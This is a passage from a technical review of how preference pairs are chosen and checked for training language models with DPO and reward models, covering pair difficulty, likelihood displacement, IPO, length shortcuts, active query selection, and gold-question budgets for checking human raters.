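Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of Argilla 7K, and one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. Keeping too few pairs also hurt performance, because only the simplest ones were left.

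Dropping hard pairs can remove much of a dataset's material on a particular subject. Mistral scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after DPO on all pairs, but only 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half. Part of the drop came from correct answers given in the wrong format, but Gao and colleagues also point out that many of the hard pairs were about mathematics. Adding back another 10% of the data raised the score to 28.6%.

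Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, measured difficulty more simply, as the difference between an AI judge's ratings of the two responses. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by this gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. The wider the gaps, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2.

Llama and Mistral were also trained on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same rating, once with good responses and once with bad ones. Llama's win rate fell from 10.2% before training to 6.3% with the good responses and 7.6% with the bad ones. Mistral's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9%.

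In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from other differences between pairs by treating one reward model as the true judge. Easier pairs gave better results for reward models, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, especially with small models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. This saves computing time but not labelling costs, because a developer has to score all the pairs to find the easiest ones.

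### Experiments that favour harder pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. A language model trained with DPO has an implicit reward for every response, which is the log of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before, multiplied by a constant. The implicit gap is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Qi and colleagues calculated this gap with a Llama 3 model already trained on preferences, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and used them to train a different model.

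| Dataset | DPO on all pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest implicit gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.5% | 15.5% | 16.7% |
| Skywork | 17.5% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 16.8% | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| RLHFlow | 17.9% | 18.1% | 19.4% |

These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, and the model started at 2.2%. Training on the hard pairs gave a higher win rate than training on a random sample of the same size for all four datasets, but only by one or two points. With 805 prompts, the typical error of a single win rate is about 1.3 points, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. Training on the random sample gave a higher win rate than training on the full data for three of the four datasets, so most pairs added little, whatever their difficulty.

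Qi and colleagues also tested Gao and colleagues' method, keeping only 10% of the pairs. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 15.7%, lower than with random selection. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' warning about keeping too few pairs.

A third answer is that pairs in the middle are the most useful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated each pair's influence, meaning how much a small training step on it would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. They sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third.

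Training on the low-influence third raised the loss on test pairs. With the high-influence third, the loss fell and then rose again, as the models became very confident about some pairs and did worse on others. Only the middle third gave steady improvement.

Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours even for a model with 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two faster-to-compute measures that rise with influence, one of which is the implicit gap, and kept the 64% of pairs in the middle range of both. Llama 3.1 8B trained on these pairs beat its pre-DPO version in 87.1% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval prompts. Training on all the pairs gave 78.4%, a random 64% gave 75.9%, and the discarded pairs gave 61.2%. Since the method discards pairs with the largest and smallest implicit gaps, the result is evidence against selecting only easy pairs or only hard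 ones.

### Why the results can all be right

A pair's rating gap measures how much higher the judge rated one response than the other, while its implicit gap measures how strongly a language model already favours that response. *Less is More* (2025) found that a reward model's gaps and implicit gaps are only weakly correlated. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the rating gaps of their easy and difficult pairs largely overlapped.

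Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two by subtracting the size of the current implicit gap from the size of a reward model's gap. The difference estimates how much the language model still has to learn from the pair. In this invented example, all the gaps are on the same scale:

| Pair | Reward model's gap | Current implicit gap | Left to learn |
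|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, already learned | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Clear winner, not yet learned | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Close call | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Someone who selects wide rating gaps will take the first two pairs, and someone who selects small implicit gaps will take the last two. Both get the second pair, which is the most useful, so both methods can beat random selection.

This doesn't fully reconcile Gao and colleagues with Qi and colleagues. The DPO loss is high exactly when the implicit gap is small or negative, so Gao and colleagues discarded the kind of pair that Qi and colleagues selected. But Gao and colleagues measured the loss with models trained on the same dataset, so a high loss meant that a pair stayed hard even after training on similar examples. Qi and colleagues measured the gap with a selector trained on other data. The two teams also trained models from different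 starting points, and Zhang and colleagues found that a pair that helps one model can harm another.

Pairs of similar quality also have more wrong labels. Suppose an AI judge's rating of each response is typically off by one point. The judge will prefer the worse response about 2% of the time when the true gap is three points, and 36% of the time when it is half a point.

Selecting pairs with small implicit gaps can concentrate labelling errors, because Qi and colleagues count a large negative gap as the smallest. A negative gap means the selector model's ranking contradicts the label, and sometimes the ranking is right. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the language model scored the correct answer 5.5 higher. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 11.7, nearly seven times the average, which would put this mislabelled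 pair near the top of the list. Subtracting their sizes gives 0.7, which is below average.

To test whether wrong labels explain the damage from hard pairs, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't help, but the result is weak evidence, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would make three-quarters wrong. Reversing only the labels that a reward model disputes is a better test, and it raised win rates by less than a point, so label errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

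The rating gap itself may also explain less of the advantage of easy pairs than it seems to. A response needs a high rating to beat another by a wide margin, so pairs with wide gaps tend to have better preferred responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the preferred response matters most in DPO. A developer who pairs excellent responses with slightly worse ones might keep much of the benefit without any easy pairs.

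### When DPO makes both responses less likely

DPO lowers its loss by widening the difference between the two log-ratios, and it can do this even while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose a model gives each of two responses 20% of the time. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) If training lowers the preferred response to 10% and the rejected one to 1%, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and the loss falls. But the model is now half as likely to give the preferred response, and 89% of the time it gives a response that wasn't in the pair.

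Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Pang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, link it to pairs whose responses are nearly alike. If two paragraphs about basil differ in only one sentence, making the rejected one less likely also makes most of the preferred one less likely.

Their remedy, MixDPO, first uses DPO on the easy pairs, whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the remaining 7,387 hard pairs. Supervised fine-tuning makes the preferred response more likely and ignores the rejected one, so it can't cause this kind of displacement.

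| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 10.2% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, which has more demanding prompts. It is also sensitive to the cut-off. When Pang and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5, so that about half the pairs were used for imitation, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 2.6%, well below the starting model's. Imitating a few thousand preferred responses improved the model, but imitating tens of thousands made it worse, perhaps because many weren't good enough to copy.

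Displacement may not be the main reason hard pairs do damage. Pang and colleagues also tested three changes to the DPO loss that other researchers had designed to prevent displacement. Models trained with these changes had win rates of 4.0% to 8.5%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary DPO. The imitation stage might help for another reason, such as limiting the long answers that DPO encourages.

### Unanimous preferences and DPO

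Easy pairs have a problem of their own under DPO. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the better response, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is log(p/(1−p)), and ideal training multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by exp(gap/β). Combining the two gives

odds after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

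As p approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit, for the same reason that a player who always wins has an infinite Bradley-Terry score. Azar and colleagues pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023) that when preferences are unanimous, the optimum gives the rejected response zero probability, however large β is.

They proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response. IPO's loss for one comparison is

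(h − 1/(2β))²

This loss is smallest when h equals 1/(2β), so training moves h towards a finite value instead of increasing it without limit. If raters disagree, each vote for the other response pulls h towards −1/(2β), and the average loss is smallest at h = (p − 1/2)/β, where p is the share of votes for the preferred response. The table shows how much each method ideally multiplies the odds.

| Raters who prefer the better response | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 0.5 |
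|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 81 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 2.7 |

A stronger penalty keeps DPO closer to the starting model when 99% of comparisons favor the same response, but has no effect when all of them do. IPO stays close to the starting model at every preference level, but it treats a 90% preference almost like a unanimous one.

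The problem also affects harder pairs, because most datasets contain only one vote per pair, and a single vote is always unanimous. More votes on a near-tie would soon produce a split, and the ideal multiplier would become finite. On a truly easy pair, dozens more votes might all agree. Training with a separate reward model is less prone to the problem, because such models usually underestimate extreme gaps, so the penalty acts on finite scores.

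Developers often stop DPO after one pass through the data, long before the model reaches this optimum. That may be why IPO shows no clear advantage in short runs. In results that Gao and colleagues compiled, IPO had a lower AlpacaEval 2 win rate than DPO with both Mistral (9.4% versus 12.5%) and Llama (14.2% versus 15.5%), although it did slightly better with Llama on Arena-Hard.

Developers can also keep the optimum finite by assuming that every label has some chance of being wrong, much as psychologists allow for lapses. Gao and colleagues tried this with an assumed error rate of 40%, and the win rates hardly changed.

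### Preference strength in reward-model training

Likelihood displacement doesn't affect reward models, but the evidence on which pairs to train them on is mixed. Wibisono and colleagues found that easier pairs gave better reward models. Qi and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the tenth of each dataset that they selected as hard. These models scored between 1.3 and 4 points higher on RewardBench than models trained on a random tenth.

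However, training on the hard tenth beat training on all the pairs for only one of the four datasets, by half a point. With the Skywork data, it scored 61.4% on RewardBench's Reasoning section, compared with 83.5% for all the pairs. A small set of hard pairs can apparently leave out a whole skill, just as a set of easy ones did for Mistral.

Large developers have mostly relied on the strength of raters' preferences. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta made the reward model separate strongly preferred responses by more. It subtracted a margin m from the reward gap before calculating the loss:

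loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − m))))

In the larger of the two versions Meta tried, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest grade. A gap of 2.2 between the two responses' scores gives a loss of 0.11 without a margin but 1.17 with a margin of 3, so training continues to widen a gap that the ordinary loss would do little to widen further.

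The margin raised accuracy by only about one and a half points on the "significantly better" pairs and about half a point overall. Accuracy varied far more with the strength of the preference. On Meta's own helpfulness data, the reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" ones, 60.9% of "slightly better" ones and 54.7% of the rest.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because the margin helped less as the dataset grew. It trained both the reward model and the DPO stage only on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" or "better". It also had people edit some preferred responses to improve them, and added a small imitation term to the DPO loss, which works against displacement.

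Developers of open models often create pairs with wide gaps in quality without paying human raters. A common method is to generate several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and keep only the highest and lowest. For Olmo 3, in 2025, the Allen Institute for AI took preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. People would also find many of these pairs easy to judge.

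### Shortcuts that separate easy pairs

When one response is far better than the other, the two usually differ in many ways, and a model can learn to rely on the wrong difference, such as length or style.

In Gao and colleagues' data, the rejected response in each of the three easiest pairs for Mistral in Argilla 7K imitates an excitable toddler. One prompt asks for spaces between the words of a run-together sentence about car roof railings. The preferred response adds them, while the rejected one imitates a toddler who giggles, bounces and explains that cars have roofs. Any rater would choose correctly, but a model could also do so without using the prompt if it learned to score giggling responses lower.

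That shortcut fails on some of the hardest pairs. One prompt asks whether a statement about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The preferred response begins "Oh my gosh!" and gushes about passports, while the rejected one is just "Yes." Gao and colleagues think this label is probably wrong. Either way, a model that had learned from the easy pairs to avoid gushing would choose the short response, and the pair would have a high loss partly for that reason.

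Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, use a different kind of easy pair to remove shortcuts. They point out that if 80% of preferred responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by picking the longer one. Ordinary training can't always reveal this mistake, because both responses in a pair address the prompt and the data contains no polished but irrelevant answers.

Their method borrows responses from other prompts:

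1. For each prompt, take its own two responses and the four responses to two other prompts chosen at random.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own responses with each borrowed one, and label its own response as better. This gives eight easy pairs.
3. Pair the borrowed responses with each other and label these six pairs as ties.

The new pairs can be labeled without human raters. If the prompt is about a drooping basil plant, even a mediocre answer about watering is labeled better than a long, well-formatted answer about tax. The tax answer still wins some pairs under its own prompt, so its length and formatting no longer predict the label. Pairs of irrelevant answers have a similar effect, because they are labeled as ties even when one answer is longer.

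With these additions, a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. The gain came mainly from Chat Hard, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, probably because many of the worse responses there also answer a different prompt. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.5% on the easy Chat section and from 94.6% to 90.6% on Reasoning.

The language models trained with the two reward models differed more. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to label data for DPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 7.27 to 8.31. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing responses with random ones from other prompts is effective.

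These gains come from the easy pairs and the ties together, so they don't show what the easy pairs would achieve alone. The automatic labels are also correct only if the borrowed response doesn't suit the new prompt. That is a safe assumption for tax advice, but a refusal or a request for more details could fit many prompts, so a developer should remove such generic responses before matching responses with new prompts.

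## How many easy comparisons to buy

An easy comparison costs as much as any other, and the developer could have bought a more informative one instead. The better the developer is at choosing informative comparisons, the more information they give up with each easy one.

### What an easy comparison displaces

Under active selection, the developer uses the answers collected so far to decide which comparisons to buy next. A common rule is to pick the comparison with the highest expected information gain. The developer trains several reward models that all fit the existing answers, then takes these steps for each candidate pair:

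1. Have each model estimate the probability that raters prefer the first response.
2. Average the estimates and measure how uncertain the average is, from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (50–50).
3. Measure how uncertain each model is on its own, average the results, and subtract.

Here is the calculation for three invented pairs and two models:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Uncertainty of the average | Average uncertainty per model | Information gain |
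|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect a near-tie | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both expect an easy win | 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| They disagree | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The near-tie scores zero because both models give each answer a 50% chance, so no answer could show which model is right. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) takes this rule from *Asking Easy Questions*, a 2019 robotics paper by Bıyık and others. As that title suggests, the third step lowers the score of any question that people couldn't answer reliably even if the developer knew the true reward, so the best query is one that is hard for the reward models but easy for the rater.

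Active selection therefore rejects an easy comparison only when the models can already predict its answer. Most gold questions meet this condition, since the developer has to know their answers in advance.

Fisher-information design scores a batch of comparisons by how much the whole batch would narrow the estimates of all the reward's weights, so it avoids asking about the same feature repeatedly. Shen and colleagues tested two versions of it on Anthropic's data with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Both learned faster and more steadily than the six other methods tested, which included picking the pairs closest to 50–50 and picking those with the widest predicted gaps. Retraining after each small batch of answers also helped. Because a reward model supplied the answers, the experiment doesn't show how much the method would save with human raters.

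*ActiveUltraFeedback* measures the savings. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two of them, and an AI judge chose the better one. The table shows how many percentage points a model gained from training on the full set of about 60,000 pairs.

| Selection rule | Language model after DPO, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
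| Most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Widest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Widest gap, with some randomness | 12.7 | 31.2 |

DPO produced better language models from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two wide-gap rules than from 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full set collected without active selection. So the rules cut the number of pairs needed by more than 80% for DPO but only about a third for reward models. They are designed to pick pairs with a clear winner, which fits the experiments in which DPO learned more from easy pairs. A developer collecting data for DPO may therefore lose little by buying some easy comparisons, as long as they are varied.

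In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), Park and Collins simulated 30 people using an assistive robot, such as a powered leg brace. In each query, the person tries a new setting for two minutes and says whether it is better than the last one. They aimed to predict a user's preferences with at most 10% error.

| How the method chose queries | Queries needed |
|---|---|
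| At random | 958 |
| By information gain (also called mutual information) | 563 |
| By expected progress near the user's point of indifference | 413 |

The last method saved 545 queries, or about 18 hours of a user's time. Each of its queries was worth about 2.3 random ones, so replacing one with an easy comparison gives up 2.3 times as much as replacing a random query. But these figures come from a test set with a large share of close pairs. When Park and Collins tested only pairs with moderate or large reward gaps, the same method reached 10% error after about 50 queries, so most of its queries had gone toward learning to predict close calls.

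Selecting by information gain also did worse than random selection on the pairs with the largest gaps. A developer who selects every comparison this way could end up with a reward model that is good at fine distinctions but weaker on obvious ones.

None of these savings were measured with human answers. Zhou and Biyik compared three selection rules and found that only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five methods they tried. But their main tests also used simulated answers, and when they switched to answers from a crowd of real people, no method predicted them well. They attribute this to differences in taste, which their model doesn't allow for.

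### The square-root rule

*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) works out how many gold questions to mix into a rater's work when the total number of answers is fixed. The raters estimate quantities, such as prices. Each estimate is the true value plus the rater's bias plus random noise that follows a bell curve. A rater who is $5 too low on average for items with known prices is probably about $5 too low for the others, so the researcher adds $5 to those estimates.

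Suppose each rater gives L answers, k of them to gold questions. If the noise in one answer has a variance of 1, the estimated bias has a variance of 1/k, so each corrected answer has a variance of 1 + 1/k. The other L − k answers go to the questions of interest, and the error on those questions shrinks in proportion to their number. The average squared error is therefore proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (L − k)

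More gold questions reduce the top of this fraction by less and less, while the bottom keeps shrinking. The error is lowest when k² + 2k = L, which gives

k = √(L + 1) − 1

This is slightly less than the square root of L. A rater who gives 100 answers should get about nine gold questions, and one who gives 400 should get about 19. The table shows how much the error grows if the developer picks a different number for the rater with 400 answers.

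| Gold questions out of 400 | Squared error compared with the best choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% higher |
| 5 | 10% higher |
| 10 | 2% higher |
| 19 | Best |
| 40 | 3% higher |
| 80 | 15% higher |
| 200 | 82% higher |

The best number of easy comparisons is 19, but anything between 10 and 40 is nearly as good, so a developer doesn't need the exact number. Even at 19, the developer loses more than those 19 answers, because the remaining uncertainty about the rater's bias adds as much error as losing another 19 would. The final error is the same as it would be with 362 answers from a rater whose bias was known exactly.

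If raters differ in how noisy they are instead of in their bias, 1/k becomes 2/k, and if they differ in both, it becomes 3/k. The best number of easy comparisons out of 400 is then about 26 in the first case and 32 in the second.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tested the rule on two real datasets. In one, 386 people predicted the winning margins of American football games, and the rule gave nearly the best number of gold questions. In the other, 155 students guessed the prices of household goods. The best number there was somewhat higher than the rule's, but following the rule did little harm.

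### When agreement does most of the work

Gold questions matter less if the researcher uses every answer to estimate all the biases and true values together. A rater who usually answers lower than colleagues on the same items probably has a low bias, even if nobody knows the true values. The best number of gold questions for a rater is then about the number of answers the rater gives divided by the square root of the number of target items (the items whose answers the researcher wants to learn). With 10,000 target items, that is four for a rater who gives 400 answers and one for a rater who gives 100. The proof assumes as many target items as raters, so these numbers are only a guide for preference data, where comparisons far outnumber raters.

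The method still needs at least one gold question per rater on average, because agreement among raters can't reveal a bias they all share. If all the students guess $5 too low, for example, their answers are still consistent with each other.

The joint method can perform badly if its assumptions are false. In one simulation, the statistical model wrongly assumed that raters had no biases. The best number of gold questions rose to almost half of all answers, and even then the joint method did worse than scoring raters on gold questions alone. A similar mistake can happen with preference data, because many joint methods treat honest disagreement about near-ties as error. The simpler method of scoring each rater on gold questions first is therefore safer for comparisons.

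### From estimates to choices

A rater who picks one of two responses has no dollar bias to correct. The main unknown is t, the share of comparisons the rater attends to. If a rater guesses on one comparison in five and picks the favoured response 70% of the time, the developer can divide the 20-point lead over chance by 0.8 to get 25 points, and conclude that attentive raters would pick it 75% of the time.

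In the price example, a gold question reveals as much about the rater's bias as any other question. With comparisons, an easy gold question reveals more. In the earlier table for this rater, an answer to a 99% pair carried 2.49 units of information about t, and an answer to a 75–25 pair carried 0.30. The 1/k in the rule becomes a/k, where a is the second number divided by the first, or 0.12. The best number of gold questions is now

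k = √(aL + a²) − a

which gives about seven out of 400. If the ordinary pairs split attentive raters 60–40, it gives about three, because the correction hardly matters when the lead over chance is small.

A developer usually wants more than seven easy comparisons per rater, partly because seven answers are enough to correct a rater's votes on average but not to decide whether to keep the rater. Telling someone who guesses on 4% of comparisons from someone who guesses on 40% takes 20 to 30 answers. Buying 30 easy comparisons instead of seven raises the squared error by about 5%, a small increase that is worth accepting to be able to replace a careless rater.

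The other reason is that raters' carefulness changes over time, whereas the rule assumes that the rater is equally careful across all 400 answers. If the developer trusts a score for only 100 answers, the original rule gives nine gold questions per hundred answers, or 36 in total. Less stable raters therefore require a larger share of gold questions.

### Letting the selection rule decide

The square-root rule fixes the number of gold questions in advance. A more flexible approach is to use active selection to decide each time between an easy comparison and an ordinary one, and psychophysicists already have a method for this.

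Their problem was the lapse rate. Prins found that letting it vary in the analysis doesn't remove the bias in the threshold and slope when a computer has chosen the trials without aiming to measure lapses. But if the computer also chooses trials to estimate the lapse rate, it uses many of them on a number that nobody wants for its own sake.

*Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (2018) likewise reports that adaptive selection fails if the model ignores lapses.

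Prins's solution, the psi-marginal method, treats the lapse rate as unknown but scores each possible trial only by how much it would narrow the estimates of the threshold and slope. It therefore chooses a very easy trial only when uncertainty about lapses is making those estimates less precise.

The same idea applies to comparisons, with the guessing rate in place of the lapse rate. If a rater has picked the favoured response in 70% of a group of similar pairs, more answers to such pairs can't show how much of the other 30% comes from guessing, so the method would add some easy comparisons. If the rater had picked each side half the time, the attentive answers would be evenly split whatever the guessing rate, so the method would add none.

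For a rater who guesses on one comparison in five, the best split of 100 answers is about 74 ordinary and 26 easy. This split estimates the attentive share of 75% with a typical error of 7.7 points, compared with 10.6 points when only five comparisons are easy. The share of easy comparisons is much higher than seven in 400 because the whole estimate comes from one rater. When many raters judge each pair, the errors in their estimated guessing rates partly cancel.

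Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated six methods with 60 to 120 trials per person. Psi-marginal was about as precise with 60 trials as the older Psi method was with 120. In the harder setting, where performance might fall again as the stimulus gets stronger, Psi failed to recognise more than a fifth of the people who answered at random, while Psi-marginal missed about 4% with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120.

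This is good evidence for giving no credit for information about unwanted quantities, but it doesn't test the method on lapses. The unwanted quantities in these simulations were slopes, and every method assumed a fixed lapse rate of 1.75%. No one seems to have tried psi-marginal selection on preference data for language models either.

Some RLHF researchers choose the rater and the comparison together. Liu, Shi and Sun describe rules that score every combination of a rater and a pair, so that a difficult comparison goes to someone likely to answer it well. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the information an answer carries about the reward gap grows with the square of the rater's consistency, so on a near-tie a rater with half the consistency provides a quarter of the information. Choosing better pairs can't make up for a rater's inattention. However, most of the scoring rules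 assume that a rater is equally consistent on every subject, which is unlikely for someone who knows a lot about cooking and little about code.

The developer should set aside a minimum number of easy comparisons for tracking drift, linking this batch to the next and testing the reward model, and use the selection rule to choose the rest. Even a good rule selects easy comparisons only to improve the current estimate of the reward, so it doesn't account for these other uses.

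### A budget for 100 raters

Suppose 100 raters each answer 400 comparisons over four weeks, at a dollar per answer. The total is $40,000. One reasonable way to divide it is this:

| Type of comparison | Per rater | Total answers | Also useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 360 | 36,000 | |
| Gold questions, about 99% agreement | 30 | 3,000 | Detecting drift, testing the reward model |
| Scale anchors, about 92% agreement | 10 | 1,000 | Detecting drift, checking attention |

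The developer starts with a bank of 400 gold pairs. If five people outside the team answer each pair to confirm that it is easy, the bank costs another $2,000, plus the time of experts who check that the agreed answers are correct. Later projects can reuse the bank if their raters haven't seen it.

Each rater gets 30 gold questions, with 20 among the first 100 comparisons and 10 spread over the remaining 300. If raters must answer at least 18 of the first 20 correctly, about 99% of careful raters and 21% of careless ones pass. The last 10 are too few to catch a slight decline in one rater, since the running test described earlier needs about 54 gold answers to detect an error rate of 10%. The developer can partly make up for this by adding a few extra gold questions after every miss.

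The team can measure drift with its gold questions, because every rater's questions are drawn at random from the same bank, which makes the team's scores comparable from week to week. The team gives about 330 gold answers in each of the last three weeks. If its accuracy falls from 97% to 90%, the measured change will typically be off by about two points, so the fall will be clear. A separate drift set of 200 answers a week would have cost $800 and been less precise.

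The developer can also use the 400 gold pairs as the regression test for each new reward model, without paying for more labels. This works only if the developer never trains on these pairs and didn't choose them by a reward model's confidence. If a reward model is nearly certain about a pair, it and similar models already get that pair right, so the pair would make a poor test. The gold pairs should also cover subjects where reward models are known to fail, such as dangerous requests.

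The anchors used to estimate the scale have to be separate from the near-unanimous pairs, because near-unanimous votes give little information about the size of a reward gap. With 1,000 anchor answers in this batch and 1,000 in the last, the developer can estimate the change in raters' consistency with a typical error of about 7%. An anchor also gives about half as much information about a rater's attention as a gold question. But careful raters will miss about one anchor in twelve, so anchors shouldn't count towards the pass mark.

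The checks take up 10% of the answers, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how many raters are careless. On a near-tie, an answer from a rater who guesses on 40% of comparisons provides about 39% as much information as one from a rater who guesses on 4%. Without checks, a careless rater's 400 answers are therefore worth about 156 careful ones. With checks, the developer will probably notice the problem after a week and hire a careful replacement, which raises the average value of that position to about 263 careful answers.

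So the checks gain about 107 answers for each careless rater and lose 40 for each careful one. They break even if 27 of the 100 raters are careless, or if 13 are careless and click completely at random.

Many teams will have fewer bad raters than that, and for them the checks are closer to insurance than to a saving. But the calculation counts only the volume of information. It leaves out the harm from uneven reward gaps when only some raters are careless, and the value of finding a broken reward model before training. The developer also can't know how many raters are careless without checking. A sensible plan is to start with the full budget and cut the number of gold questions for raters who build up a good record.

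Active selection can save more answers than the checks use. If it saves a third of the answers, as it did for reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, then 36,000 selected comparisons are as useful as 54,000 random ones. That would save 18,000 answers, compared with the 4,000 used for checks, provided the saving holds up with human raters.

### Other ways to check raters

The alternatives are to have experts audit a rater's work, to give the same pair to a second rater, or to ask the same rater twice. The table shows how many extra answers each method needs to tell the careful rater from the careless one, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. It assumes that attentive raters split 88–12 on ordinary pairs, as in the earlier example on drift, and that experts choose as attentive raters do.

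| Method | Extra answers per rater | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 30 | Mistakes on hard pairs, changes in taste |
| Expert audit | 210 | Carelessness that looks like a difference of opinion |
| Second rater | 230 | Carelessness or bias that the whole team shares |
| Same rater again | 190–590 | Shortcuts, such as always picking the longer response |

For 100 raters, gold questions would cost $3,000 and expert audits $21,000, even if experts charged no more than ordinary raters. But audits can reveal problems that gold questions miss, such as a rater who reads everything and still believes false claims. Developers can reduce the cost by auditing only pairs that depend on a checkable fact and by starting with raters whose gold scores are doubtful.

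Answers from second raters also make the label for each pair more reliable. A project like HelpSteer3, which already collects at least three answers per pair, can run this check without buying more. It should still include some gold questions, since raters may disagree either because the whole team is guessing or because the pairs are close.

Asking a rater the same question twice is the least efficient way to find careless raters. The higher figure in the table applies if attentive raters repeat 68% of their choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and it exceeds the 400 comparisons in the whole job. The lower figure applies if they repeat 79%. Repeats are better used to measure how firm people's preferences are, and a small set shared by the whole team is enough for that.

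Response times cost nothing to collect, because the software can record them automatically. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave a little (0.035 bits).

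Response times could therefore help to separate near-ties from pairs that raters didn't examine properly, which votes alone can't do. But the evidence comes from a task that takes a second or two. Someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, so the developer would first have to adjust the times for response length and each person's reading speed.
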